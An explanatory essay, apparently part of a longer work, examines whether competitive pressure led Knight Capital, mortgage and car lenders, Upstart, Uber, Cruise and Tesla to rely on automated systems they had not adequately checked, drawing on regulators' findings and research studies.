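The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, 29 days before it began. Knight had strong commercial reasons to be ready. It paid retail brokers to send it their customers' orders and made money by trading against those orders. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the exchange designed the programme partly to take this business back, so Knight's deadline was the launch date of a competitor's product.

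Losing even one customer could hurt Knight, because retail brokers sometimes send nearly all their orders to a single firm. Charles Schwab sent 99% of its orders to UBS in one quarter, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC approves NYSE's program to lure orders from individuals*. Knight had also just reported an 81% fall in quarterly profit, partly because of losses on Facebook's chaotic stock market debut, according to NDTV's *Knight Capital weighing legal options for Facebook IPO losses*.

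The most direct evidence about motive is a New York Times report published that week, *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012). People briefed on the matter told the newspaper that Knight had pushed to introduce the system to keep its customers, and taking part on "Day 1" promised bragging rights and extra profits. At least two competitors said they chose not to write new software for the launch. The head of share trading at another firm called the time between the software's approval and its use "incredibly quick". A press report reprinted in Pension Pulse's *Knightmare on Wall Street?* (2012) also said that Knight rushed as its deadline approached and did not fix all the problems.

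None of these people gave their names, and the competitors had a reason to look careful while Knight's customers were deciding where to take their business. Knight's management never publicly blamed the deadline. Joyce called the fault "a bug, but a large bug" and said it had "nothing to do" with the exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *Knight has 'all hands on deck' after $440 million bug* (2012). Six weeks later he told investors, "In effect, we kicked the beehive," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). But a chief executive under investigation by the SEC would be unlikely to volunteer that his firm had hurried, so his silence proves little.

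### Faults older than the deadline

The deadline cannot explain why Knight left Power Peg on its servers in 2003 or failed to retest it in 2005. The programme was not a surprise either. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012) records that the exchange applied for permission on 19 October 2011, more than nine months before the launch. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) cites exchange officials as saying that several firms, including Knight, had successfully tested the system earlier in 2012. However, a firm may not want to finish software for a programme that the regulator could still reject or change.

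Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the group responsible for the router did not. The groups had the same chief executive and many of the same rivals, so competition is a poor explanation for the difference. The router group may, however, have been under more pressure than the rest.

Knight's managers also seem to have thought the firm had the checks it needed, whereas a manager in the two-firm game knowingly skips a check because skipping it is profitable. The SEC found that all eight senior employees who signed statements for the annual review of Knight's controls believed the firm complied with the market access rule. They believed this partly because the original review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

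An earlier accident could have corrected that belief. In October 2011 a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend exercise, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. This looks more like the narrow repairs and gradual drift that accident researchers describe than a decision to beat a rival.

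The SEC's order does not name competition as a cause of the loss, but this is weak evidence that competition played no part. The SEC had to show that Knight broke a rule, which does not require explaining why. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), written from the viewpoint of web engineering, warns against reading the order as a post-mortem, which engineers write to explain how an accident happened.

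Someone who blames competition can also reply that competitive pressure had existed for as long as the faults had. The New York Times reported that the need to stay competitive had steadily shortened the time between writing trading software and using it. Exchanges were competing too, and each change to their rules gave brokers more work. By early August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange had made 35 rule changes that year and Nasdaq 93, or about four a week between them. A team always preparing for the next change may never get round to deleting old code. This is plausible, but nobody has published budgets or e-mails showing that it happened in the router group.

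### How other firms met the same date

Other firms faced the same launch, and Fortune found no sign that Knight's rivals had similar problems. The two unnamed competitors avoided the risk by waiting, but others took part. Financial Advisor's *Bats plans retail stock program to rival NYSE initiative* reports that by 9 August the firms using the programme included Hudson River Trading, Getco, RGM Advisors, Tradebot and two units of Virtu. Some of them may have joined a few days late, and they may have been luckier than Knight. Even so, the deadline did not force every firm into an accident.

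Waiting would probably have cost Knight little at first. On 9 August almost 2.7 million shares traded through the programme, whereas Knight's market-making unit had averaged 3.1 billion shares a day in June. If Knight had earned a whole cent on each of those 2.7 million shares, missing a month at that volume would have cost it about $600,000. Knight could not have known this in advance, and it may have worried more about what customers would think of its absence.

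A delay might not have prevented the accident. Suppose a technician has a 0.5% chance of missing any one server when working calmly and a 1% chance when hurried. The chance of missing at least one of eight servers is then about 4% when calm and 8% when hurried. If a second person checks the work and catches nine in ten misses, the hurried figure drops to 0.8%. In this invented example, hurrying doubles the risk, while skipping the second check multiplies it by ten.

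So the deadline explains why Knight was installing new code that week, and it may have contributed to the technician's mistake. It does much less to explain the missing checks, most of which Knight could have added at any time in the previous seven years. Without the exchange's programme, Knight would probably have had the same unchecked router, and a later release could have set off the same fault.

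Competition seems to have influenced how much Knight automated. In *Lifetime Achievement* (Flanagan 2014), Joyce says that in about 2005, when Knight still combined manual and automated trading, "the world was just passing us by". Knight then converted fully to automation, despite resistance inside the firm. If his account is right, competition pushed Knight to delegate trading to machines but did not stop it from checking them.

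### What the loss taught the market

Knight paid for most of its own mistake. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reported that the loss was about four times the firm's 2011 profit of $115.2 million, and that its shares fell 75% in two days. Vanguard, Fidelity and Citigroup took their trading elsewhere, although some other customers came back within two days. On 6 August, six investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that Knight also wrote off $143 million for its weaker brand and competitive position. Getco, one of the firms that had joined the exchange's programme, took Knight over in July 2013. The SEC's $12 million fine added less than 3% to the trading loss.

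Some of the harm fell on outsiders. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought or sold at distorted prices. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. But many traders on the other side of Knight's trades profited. Harm to outsiders also cannot explain why a firm would risk its own survival to save an hour of a technician's time.

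The market punished Knight severely, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but late. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least 14 July 2011, the day the market access rule first applied. At Joyce's figure of 4 million trades a day, Knight made about a billion trades between then and the accident. Customers kept sending orders, and the SEC brought no case until after the loss. The market access rule bound every broker, but it did not help while Knight wrongly believed it was complying.

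Joyce drew a different lesson, telling investors in September 2012 that firms should be able to undo trades made in error because there was "no reason to put a firm at risk" over a big mistake. Cancelling the trades would have saved Knight, but it would also have taken money from traders who had dealt with it in good faith. Firms would also have less reason to prevent errors if they expected to be able to undo them.

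The chief risk officer of Tower Research Capital, another high-frequency trading firm, later said that such firms had "learned a lot" from Knight's loss, according to *HFT firms 'learned a lot' from Knight Capital loss*. But not every firm learned quickly, since Merrill Lynch's violations continued into 2014.

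## Does anyone see a weak lending model before the losses come?

Knight Capital learned within an hour that something was wrong with its software. A lender whose software approves bad loans may not find out for years, because even borrowers who eventually default usually make their first few payments. In the meantime the lender collects interest and gains customers, so competition could push lenders to delegate too much long before anybody notices.

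### How a machine decides on a loan

A credit score is a number that summarises how someone has handled debt, and lenders use it to predict whether that person will repay. The best-known American score is FICO. In automated underwriting, software combines the score with other facts from the application, then approves the loan, refuses it or passes the application to a human reviewer.

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) describes how lenders usually predict default. The lender fits a statistical model, traditionally a logistic regression, to old loans whose outcomes it knows. The model weights each fact about an applicant and adds the weighted values to get a total, z. The predicted chance of default is then eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ). If z is −3, the chance is about 5%. If a record of missed payments raises z to −2, the chance is about 12%, and a lender that accepts at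 most 8% will refuse the loan. When nobody has to value a house, the lender can decide almost instantly.

*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes how programmers in the early 1990s first tried to copy the reasoning of human underwriters, the staff who decide on mortgage applications. This failed because underwriters relied on intuition in borderline cases. Predicting defaults from data worked much better. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, put the results on a one-page worksheet for adding up a loan's "risk units". Loans with 15 or fewer passed. Very high debt payments relative to income added 30 units, but a FICO score above 790 subtracted 16, so a borrower with both could pass with 14. A borrower with low debt payments and a score of 640 failed with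 17.

### Machines that beat the underwriters

Freddie Mac soon compared the worksheet with human underwriters, using about 1,000 loans it had bought that its quality-control staff had doubts about. Scoring 700 of them on the worksheet took a few hours, while underwriters needed six months to review all 1,000. Both methods accepted about half of the loans, but not the same ones. During the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as loans that passed. Loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they approved. Foote and colleagues point out that defaults are rare, so a single underwriter seldom sees enough of them to learn which combinations of risks are dangerous.

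Freddie Mac gave its software more authority as this evidence came in. The 1995 version of its automated system accepted about 45% of the same loans, and the 2000 version accepted 87%. Even in that larger group, borrowers fell seriously behind on payments less often than those whose loans the underwriters had approved. This is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to behave. But the loans were still from the mid-1990s, so the test could not show how the 2000 version would perform if house prices fell.

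A large American car lender later ran a better test, which Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied in *Rise of the Machines*. The lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the software or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 6.8% less likely to default. Part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

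The software did especially well where underwriters had a reason to work around the company's rules. The company required special approval and a higher interest rate if a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters, who were bidding against other lenders for each loan, tended to offer risky borrowers good terms on loans just below that limit. After three years, the software's loans in this group had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. Competition seems to have weakened human judgement here, and delegating the decision to a machine limited the damage.

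So a lender that delegates more does not necessarily make worse loans. But a lender can rely on a machine beyond what it has checked, even if the machine is better than people. Suppose a lender's underwriters make loans that lose 5% in ordinary years and 8% in a downturn, which comes one year in ten. Software whose loans lose 3% in ordinary years and 15% in a downturn loses less on average, 4.2% compared with 5.3%. But a lender that can survive losses of up to 10% would go bankrupt in the first downturn if it used the software. If it has tested the software only in ordinary years, it has good evidence that the software beats its staff, but almost none about how much it would lose in a downturn.

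A well-verified model can also be a poor choice. A lender might know exactly how often a crude model fails, because it has used the model through several downturns, and know that its underwriters would do better.

The car-loan company's experiment was an unusually thorough test of the software's average performance. But it began in 2013, during a long economic expansion, so it cannot establish how the software would have performed in a deep recession.

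### Results that arrive two years late

Kiefer and Mayock count a mortgage as a default if, within two years, the borrower falls at least 90 days behind or something worse happens. A lender in January 2007 therefore had complete results only for loans made before the end of 2004. The default rate was 3.5% for house-purchase loans made in 2004 and 11.8% for those made in 2007.

Kiefer and Mayock tested how well models carry over from one year to another. They fitted one to each year's mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and used it to predict defaults in all the other years. The model fitted to 2006 loans missed 37% of the defaults on house-purchase loans made in 2007. A real lender would probably have done worse, since nobody in 2007 had two years of results for 2006 loans.

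They then gave the models the following two years of local house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates, which no lender could have known. The 2006 model still missed 12% of the 2007 defaults on purchase loans and 32% of those on refinanced loans. A machine-learning method that combined the votes of 2,000 decision trees typically did worse than logistic regression, so more sophisticated software did not solve the problem, at least with the few facts that mortgage records contain.

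Models also overpredicted defaults. The one fitted to 2007 loans predicted more than four times as many defaults on 2015 purchase loans as occurred. A lender that relied on it would have turned away many good customers, and a competitor with a more optimistic model would have looked smarter. This makes it hard for a careful lender to defend its caution during a boom, because it can be right about the next downturn and still lose business every year until then.

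The 3/n rule is little help here because a lender may have millions of loans from years when house prices were rising and still never have tested its model in a falling market.

### When lenders stopped asking questions

A model can also fail because the people around it change what they do. Before 2008, American lenders increasingly sold their mortgages for securitisation, in which a company pools many loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studies subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit records. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans this way in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

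Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer might learn in an interview, such as that the applicant was about to lose a job. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information. It costs money to collect, and investors would not pay more for a loan because a lender said it had collected it. A lender that planned to sell the loan therefore had little reason to do so.

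Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and ten of them would default. A loan officer spots six of the ten and turns them down. Of the 94 who get loans, four default, or about 4%. A model fitted to these loans will predict a 4% default rate for people with that score. That prediction is accurate partly because of the loan officer's screening, so if the lender stops interviewing applicants, the default rate will rise to 10% even with the same model and similar applicants.

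Rajan and colleagues found this pattern in real loans. They fitted a model to subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later ones. For loans from 2004, it predicted that about 6% would default within two years, but 13.9% did. Its errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom soft information matters most. As a control, they used earlier loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, and the errors averaged about zero.

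Falling house prices cannot explain the 2004 result, because national prices were still higher two years later. They explain much more of the error for loans made in 2006. A model updated every year had an error of 15.1 percentage points on those loans, which fell to 6.1 once Rajan and colleagues took house prices into account.

Someone could therefore have seen the problem before the crash. The model underestimated defaults on loans made in 2001, and two years of results for those loans were available by the end of 2003. An analyst with the data could have compared the predictions with the results in a few days, or weeks at most. Yet the rating agency Standard & Poor's waited until November 2007 to raise its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%. Few people had a reason to look closely while house prices were rising, because investors could sell the house after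 a default and probably lost little.

Lax screening probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Kiefer and Mayock found that models kept failing after 2008, when the kind of securitisation Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared.

### Who paid for the bad loans

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared similar loans that differed in how easily lenders could sell them. Investors were wary of borrowers with FICO scores below 620. Among loans with little documentation, lenders securitised more than twice as many just above 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above 620 were 10% to 25% more likely to default within two years than the average of 5%. That is an extra half to one percentage point, even though their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. Keys and colleagues conclude that lenders checked borrowers less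 carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

Other economists have disputed this. Freddie Mac had told lenders in 1995 to review applicants below 620 in particular detail, so lenders may have been stricter with them whether or not they planned to sell the loans. If so, the jump in defaults at 620 still shows that less checking led to worse loans, but not that selling the loans caused lenders to check less.

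The terms of sale gave lenders a reason to be careless. According to Rajan and colleagues, investors could typically return a loan only if the borrower defaulted within three months. If borrowers defaulted at an even rate over the first two years, the lender would bear the loss on only one default in eight. Investors bore most of the other losses, and many borrowers lost their homes. The lender's own expected loss, L in the two-firm game, was therefore a small part of the total.

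Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae could make lenders buy back loans that had broken the two companies' guidelines, which shifted losses back to the lenders. They did this more often after house prices fell, and lenders began to follow the guidelines more carefully, according to Foote and colleagues. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that firms take more care once they have to pay for their errors.

All of this could have happened without competition, because even a lender with no rivals would have had little reason to interview applicants if it could sell the loans at the same price without doing so.

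### What new lenders did to established ones

Competition seems to have made matters worse. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) examined more than 50 million mortgage applications from 387 American metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. It compared how the share of applications lenders refused changed as competitors entered each area, controlling for house prices, incomes, unemployment and securitisation.

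In the subprime market, lenders refused fewer applicants where they had more competitors. When the number of competitors was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas and years), the refusal rate was 3 percentage points lower. When new lenders gained market share, the subprime lenders already in the area also began refusing fewer applicants. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues think the newcomers, who could borrow more cheaply, forced existing lenders to lower their standards to keep customers.

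This comes closer than most evidence to the ideal test, in which a rival enters and the same firm then checks less. The number of competitors made no significant difference in the prime market, which serves borrowers with good credit records. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues suggest this is because lenders there can learn more from borrowers' credit histories. If so, competition does the most damage where customers are hardest to check.

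This evidence has two weaknesses. New lenders choose where to open, and they may have chosen places where local lenders were about to relax their standards anyway. Refusal rates are also an indirect measure of checking, since a lender with a better model might safely approve more people. In the published version of the study, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues (2012) emphasize the rapid growth in demand for loans.

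Foote and colleagues doubt that changes in lending rules caused the boom of the 2000s. The average new mortgage grew at about the same rate across the income distribution, whereas it should have grown fastest among people with low incomes if lenders had suddenly stopped caring about income. This pattern suggests that borrowers and lenders everywhere expected house prices to keep rising. The relation between income and mortgage size had weakened earlier, in the 1990s, when lenders adopted automated underwriting. They had good reason to change their rules then, because they learned from the new models that a borrower's initial ratio of payments to income predicted default poorly.

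The timing is also evidence against automation as the cause. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had automated systems by 1995, years before the worst loans. Lenders later became less careful about collecting the information that the software ignored, and they kept less of the loss. Shared optimism can explain much of this without competition, because a lender that is sure house prices will rise sees little reason to check loans carefully. But optimism alone does not explain why established subprime lenders became less strict when newcomers took a larger share of their market.

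The mortgage boom therefore supports only part of the argument that competition pushes firms to delegate more than they can verify. Competition probably made subprime lenders check less, but there is much less evidence that it made them hand more decisions to machines.

### What an outside monitor could check at Upstart

A lending model may also refuse creditworthy applicants. The lender will never find this error in its record of defaults, because these applicants never got a loan to repay. They bear much of the harm, and if most of them belong to one group, the model may also be discriminatory.

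Upstart, an American company whose machine-learning model assesses loan applicants, let outsiders look for this problem after critics objected to its use of unusual information, such as applicants' education. In December 2020 it signed an agreement with two campaigning organisations, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), which published the text. Under the agreement, the law firm Relman Colfax would act as an independent monitor and test whether the model put any legally protected group at a disadvantage and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model could predict defaults as well.

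The monitor, who worked with two firms of data specialists, issued four public reports. In the second, Relman Colfax reported that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The comparison did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness, so it did not by itself prove that Upstart had broken the law. Under the monitor's method, however, the gap was enough to require a search for a fairer model.

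Other results favoured Upstart. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the monitor found no disparities in the prices borrowers paid, and no evidence that any single variable was a close stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. However, the tests could not rule out that several harmless-looking variables acted as a stand-in when the model combined them, a limit the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) acknowledged at the time.

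By September 2022 the monitor had identified a less discriminatory model that would probably have been good enough to use. But Relman Colfax reports that Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same method to its current and later models. If a supplier updates its model faster than anyone can examine it, outsiders can't fully verify the version in use, even when the supplier cooperates fully.

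The parties never agreed on how accurate a fairer model has to be. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the proposed alternative model because it thought the model would lose too much accuracy. Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim. Relman Colfax argued that nobody knows exactly how well any model will perform, so a fair comparison has to allow for a range of uncertainty. According to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024), the final report called this issue "critical".

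For example, suppose a lender tests its existing model and a fairer one on separate samples of 10,000 approved loans, and finds default rates of 5.0% and 5.2%. The difference has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The fairer model's true default rate could be slightly lower than the existing model's or noticeably higher. A lender that insists on an equal result will reject the fairer model, while a monitor who accepts any difference within the margin of error will approve it. More data would narrow the range, but the lender would have to wait to see whether more loans default, and by then it may have changed the model again.

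After more than three years, outsiders with access to the model had answered several questions about fairness but had not settled the most important one. Competition may have made Upstart less willing to compromise, since a lender whose model is less accurate than its rivals' can lose money or customers. But Upstart gave accuracy as its reason, and it might have refused even without a competitor.

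### What the rules require in late 2026

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal if they ask, and many lenders send them automatically. Lenders cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low, and the law has no exception for complex models. A reason such as "too many recent missed payments" helps people correct mistakes in their credit records, but nobody can judge from it whether the model predicts defaults well.

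In guidance on model risk first issued in 2011, bank regulators advise banks to have people who did not build a model challenge it, and to compare its predictions with what happens. The April 2026 revision does not cover generative or agentic AI. The guidance is for banks, and Kiefer and Mayock note that other companies' share of new mortgages rose from 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. A careful bank may therefore compete with lenders that face no such expectation.

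The legal basis for searches like Relman Colfax's has weakened. That basis is the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a lender may have to replace a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group if a less discriminatory one would also meet its business needs. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has moved to remove this doctrine from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

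European law gives applicants more protection against automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rules just by having an employee sign the refusal. In 2025 the court held that an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

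The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the systems themselves. It classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for software that detects fraud. Suppliers will have to document and test such systems, and lenders will have to assign competent people to oversee them. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. A lender that starts using a new model on that day will not have two years of results for even its first loans until December 2029.

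## Does the market reward the careful maker of autopilots?

A lender can go for years without learning that its model is bad, but a car company and the public usually hear about a serious crash within days. If the market rewards careful firms anywhere, it should do so here. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it does, citing the correlation between safety and market success across Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber.

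### Who has to watch the road

A driver-assistance system, which engineers call level 2, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car drives itself and needs nobody to watch, as long as it stays within the area and conditions its maker designed it for.

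With driver assistance, the driver checks the machine's decisions as it makes them. If the driver stops paying attention, the car is in effect driving itself, although nobody has shown that it can do so safely. The level of automation also affects who pays for a crash, because a company can blame the driver if it sells driver assistance but not if it runs driverless taxis.

No company can prove that its cars are safe before it puts them on public roads. American drivers have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a company would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. Every company therefore has to start with some other safeguard, such as a person in the car or a small fleet.

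### Uber removed the second person

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

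The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision, and to rely on the human operator instead. The operator was behind the wheel, streaming a television show on her phone.

Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied mainly on the operator to catch errors. Until autumn 2017, each test car had two people, one to watch the road and one to log what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, and told the NTSB that this change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car.

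Uber also filmed each operator but seldom reviewed the recordings. Those it did review from between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking its rule against phones. On her last trip, the operator in Tempe looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. If she had done the same on earlier shifts, a supervisor could have noticed within minutes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched her recordings.

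Another safeguard, the Volvo's own emergency braking, was harder to keep. Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber solved these conflicts and made Volvo's braking available alongside its own software.

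The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The board's chairman said Uber "did not make safety the top priority" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). The board's findings do not mention competition. Uber did feel competitive pressure, since its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told Business Insider in 2016 that self-driving cars were "basically existential" for the company. But Kalanick had resigned before Uber removed the second operator, and a company without rivals might also want to run more test cars with the same staff.

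After the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state, and Uber then ended its testing there. But in April 2019, thirteen months after Herzberg's death, investors agreed to put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Uber transferred the unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020, during the pandemic, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Narayanan and Kapoor call safety "a factor" in the unit's failure. It probably was, but the unit was also very expensive, and Uber was short of money.

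### Cruise tried to outrun Waymo

Cruise, which General Motors owned, delegated more than Uber had. From September 2021 it carried passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

Two investigations of the accident are public because Cruise (2024) filed them with a California regulator. One, by the engineering firm Exponent, explains why the car dragged the woman. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the car used to locate a collision could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, after which Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over instead of stopping on the spot. The car was already in the outermost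 lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off again to find a place to stop. It reached 7.7 mph before another monitor detected that one wheel was turning differently from the rest and stopped the car.

Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but would then have realised that something was wrong and stayed put. This was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Even a clean record over that distance would have been compatible with a true rate of one such injury every 1.7 million miles. Cruise could have used simulation to test what its cars do after a collision, without driving any miles, although its engineers might not have thought of a case where only the victim's leg was visible. Neither investigation examined Cruise's safety processes in general, so they do not show how much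 Cruise had checked before it removed the drivers.

Cruise made things worse the next day. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials, but staff did not point it out in those meetings. They played a video of the accident, or tried to over a poor internet connection. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. But Cruise later admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, a false report to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

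The evidence of competitive pressure is better at Cruise than at Uber. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) cites anonymous people who attended management meetings. They said that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was determined to become established across the country before Waymo, and compared this to the early contest between Uber and Lyft. After several incidents, Cruise staff discussed running fewer cars in parts of San Francisco, and GM executives asked whether Cruise's processes were robust enough, but Vogt dismissed the concerns. Craig Glidden, who helped to run Cruise after Vogt resigned, made a similar point under his own name, saying that "Cruise was really moving fast and other competitors were not" (*The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business*, The Star, 2024).

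If Glidden is right, Cruise was closer to the firm in the two-firm game that skips its checks while its rival keeps checking. It did not cut corners to keep up with a rival that was already doing so. Competition can tempt a firm to skip checks even when it is not yet losing anything.

Cruise paid $500,000 to settle the criminal charge. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, KSFO reported, and California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023, so the three penalties together equal about five hours of that year's losses. California did far more damage by suspending Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. Within weeks Cruise had stopped operating nationwide, and it then dismissed nine executives and about a quarter of its staff.

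General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi unit, Cruise, in December 2024 after investing more than $10 billion, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM cited the time and money it would still need and an "increasingly competitive" market. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reported that Cruise was by then resuming operations, so the accident did not close it directly. But the accident had set Cruise back a year while Waymo expanded, and catching up would have been expensive.

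### Tesla left the checking to its customers

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Tesla tells drivers to supervise it constantly, so the question is whether Tesla made sure they did.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded about half because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be irrelevant. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) describes the remaining 467. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to, and 14 people died in these crashes. For 109, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, which was at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19.

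The drivers had nevertheless passed Tesla's test of whether they were paying attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) calls Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that did so much of the driving. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested allowed the adjustment and then resumed steering. Competitors also chose more modest names, with words such as "assist".

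Tesla's checks after the fact were also incomplete, so it did not know how often cars on Autopilot crashed. Its cars automatically reported crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device had gone off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. Most other makers relied on customers to report crashes, so they probably didn't know how often their cars crashed either.

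Other carmakers sold better monitoring, so it was evidently possible at a reasonable price, and it is hard to argue that competition forced Tesla to do without it. Customers may have preferred a car with fewer reminders to pay attention, which would be a competitive reason, but NHTSA's documents do not include Tesla's reasons for its design. In 2016 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, gave a reason not to delay Autopilot that would apply with or without rivals. He wrote that Autopilot, used correctly, was already safer than a human driver alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or lawsuits.

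In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars by sending them new software. The update made the warnings more prominent and, Teslarati reported, locked drivers out of automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the new software was good enough.

Juries have mostly had to decide how much of the blame belongs to the driver. Tesla won two trials in California in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held it 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The company was worth about $1 trillion at the time, roughly four thousand times the award.

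Tesla has since begun to remove the driver. It started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car, and by August 2026 the cars seemed to be running without one, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) recounted eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's newer service, which uses the purpose-built Cybercab. Four of them happened on driverless trips at about 8 km/h at most. Both of the crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a test driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far the cars drove.

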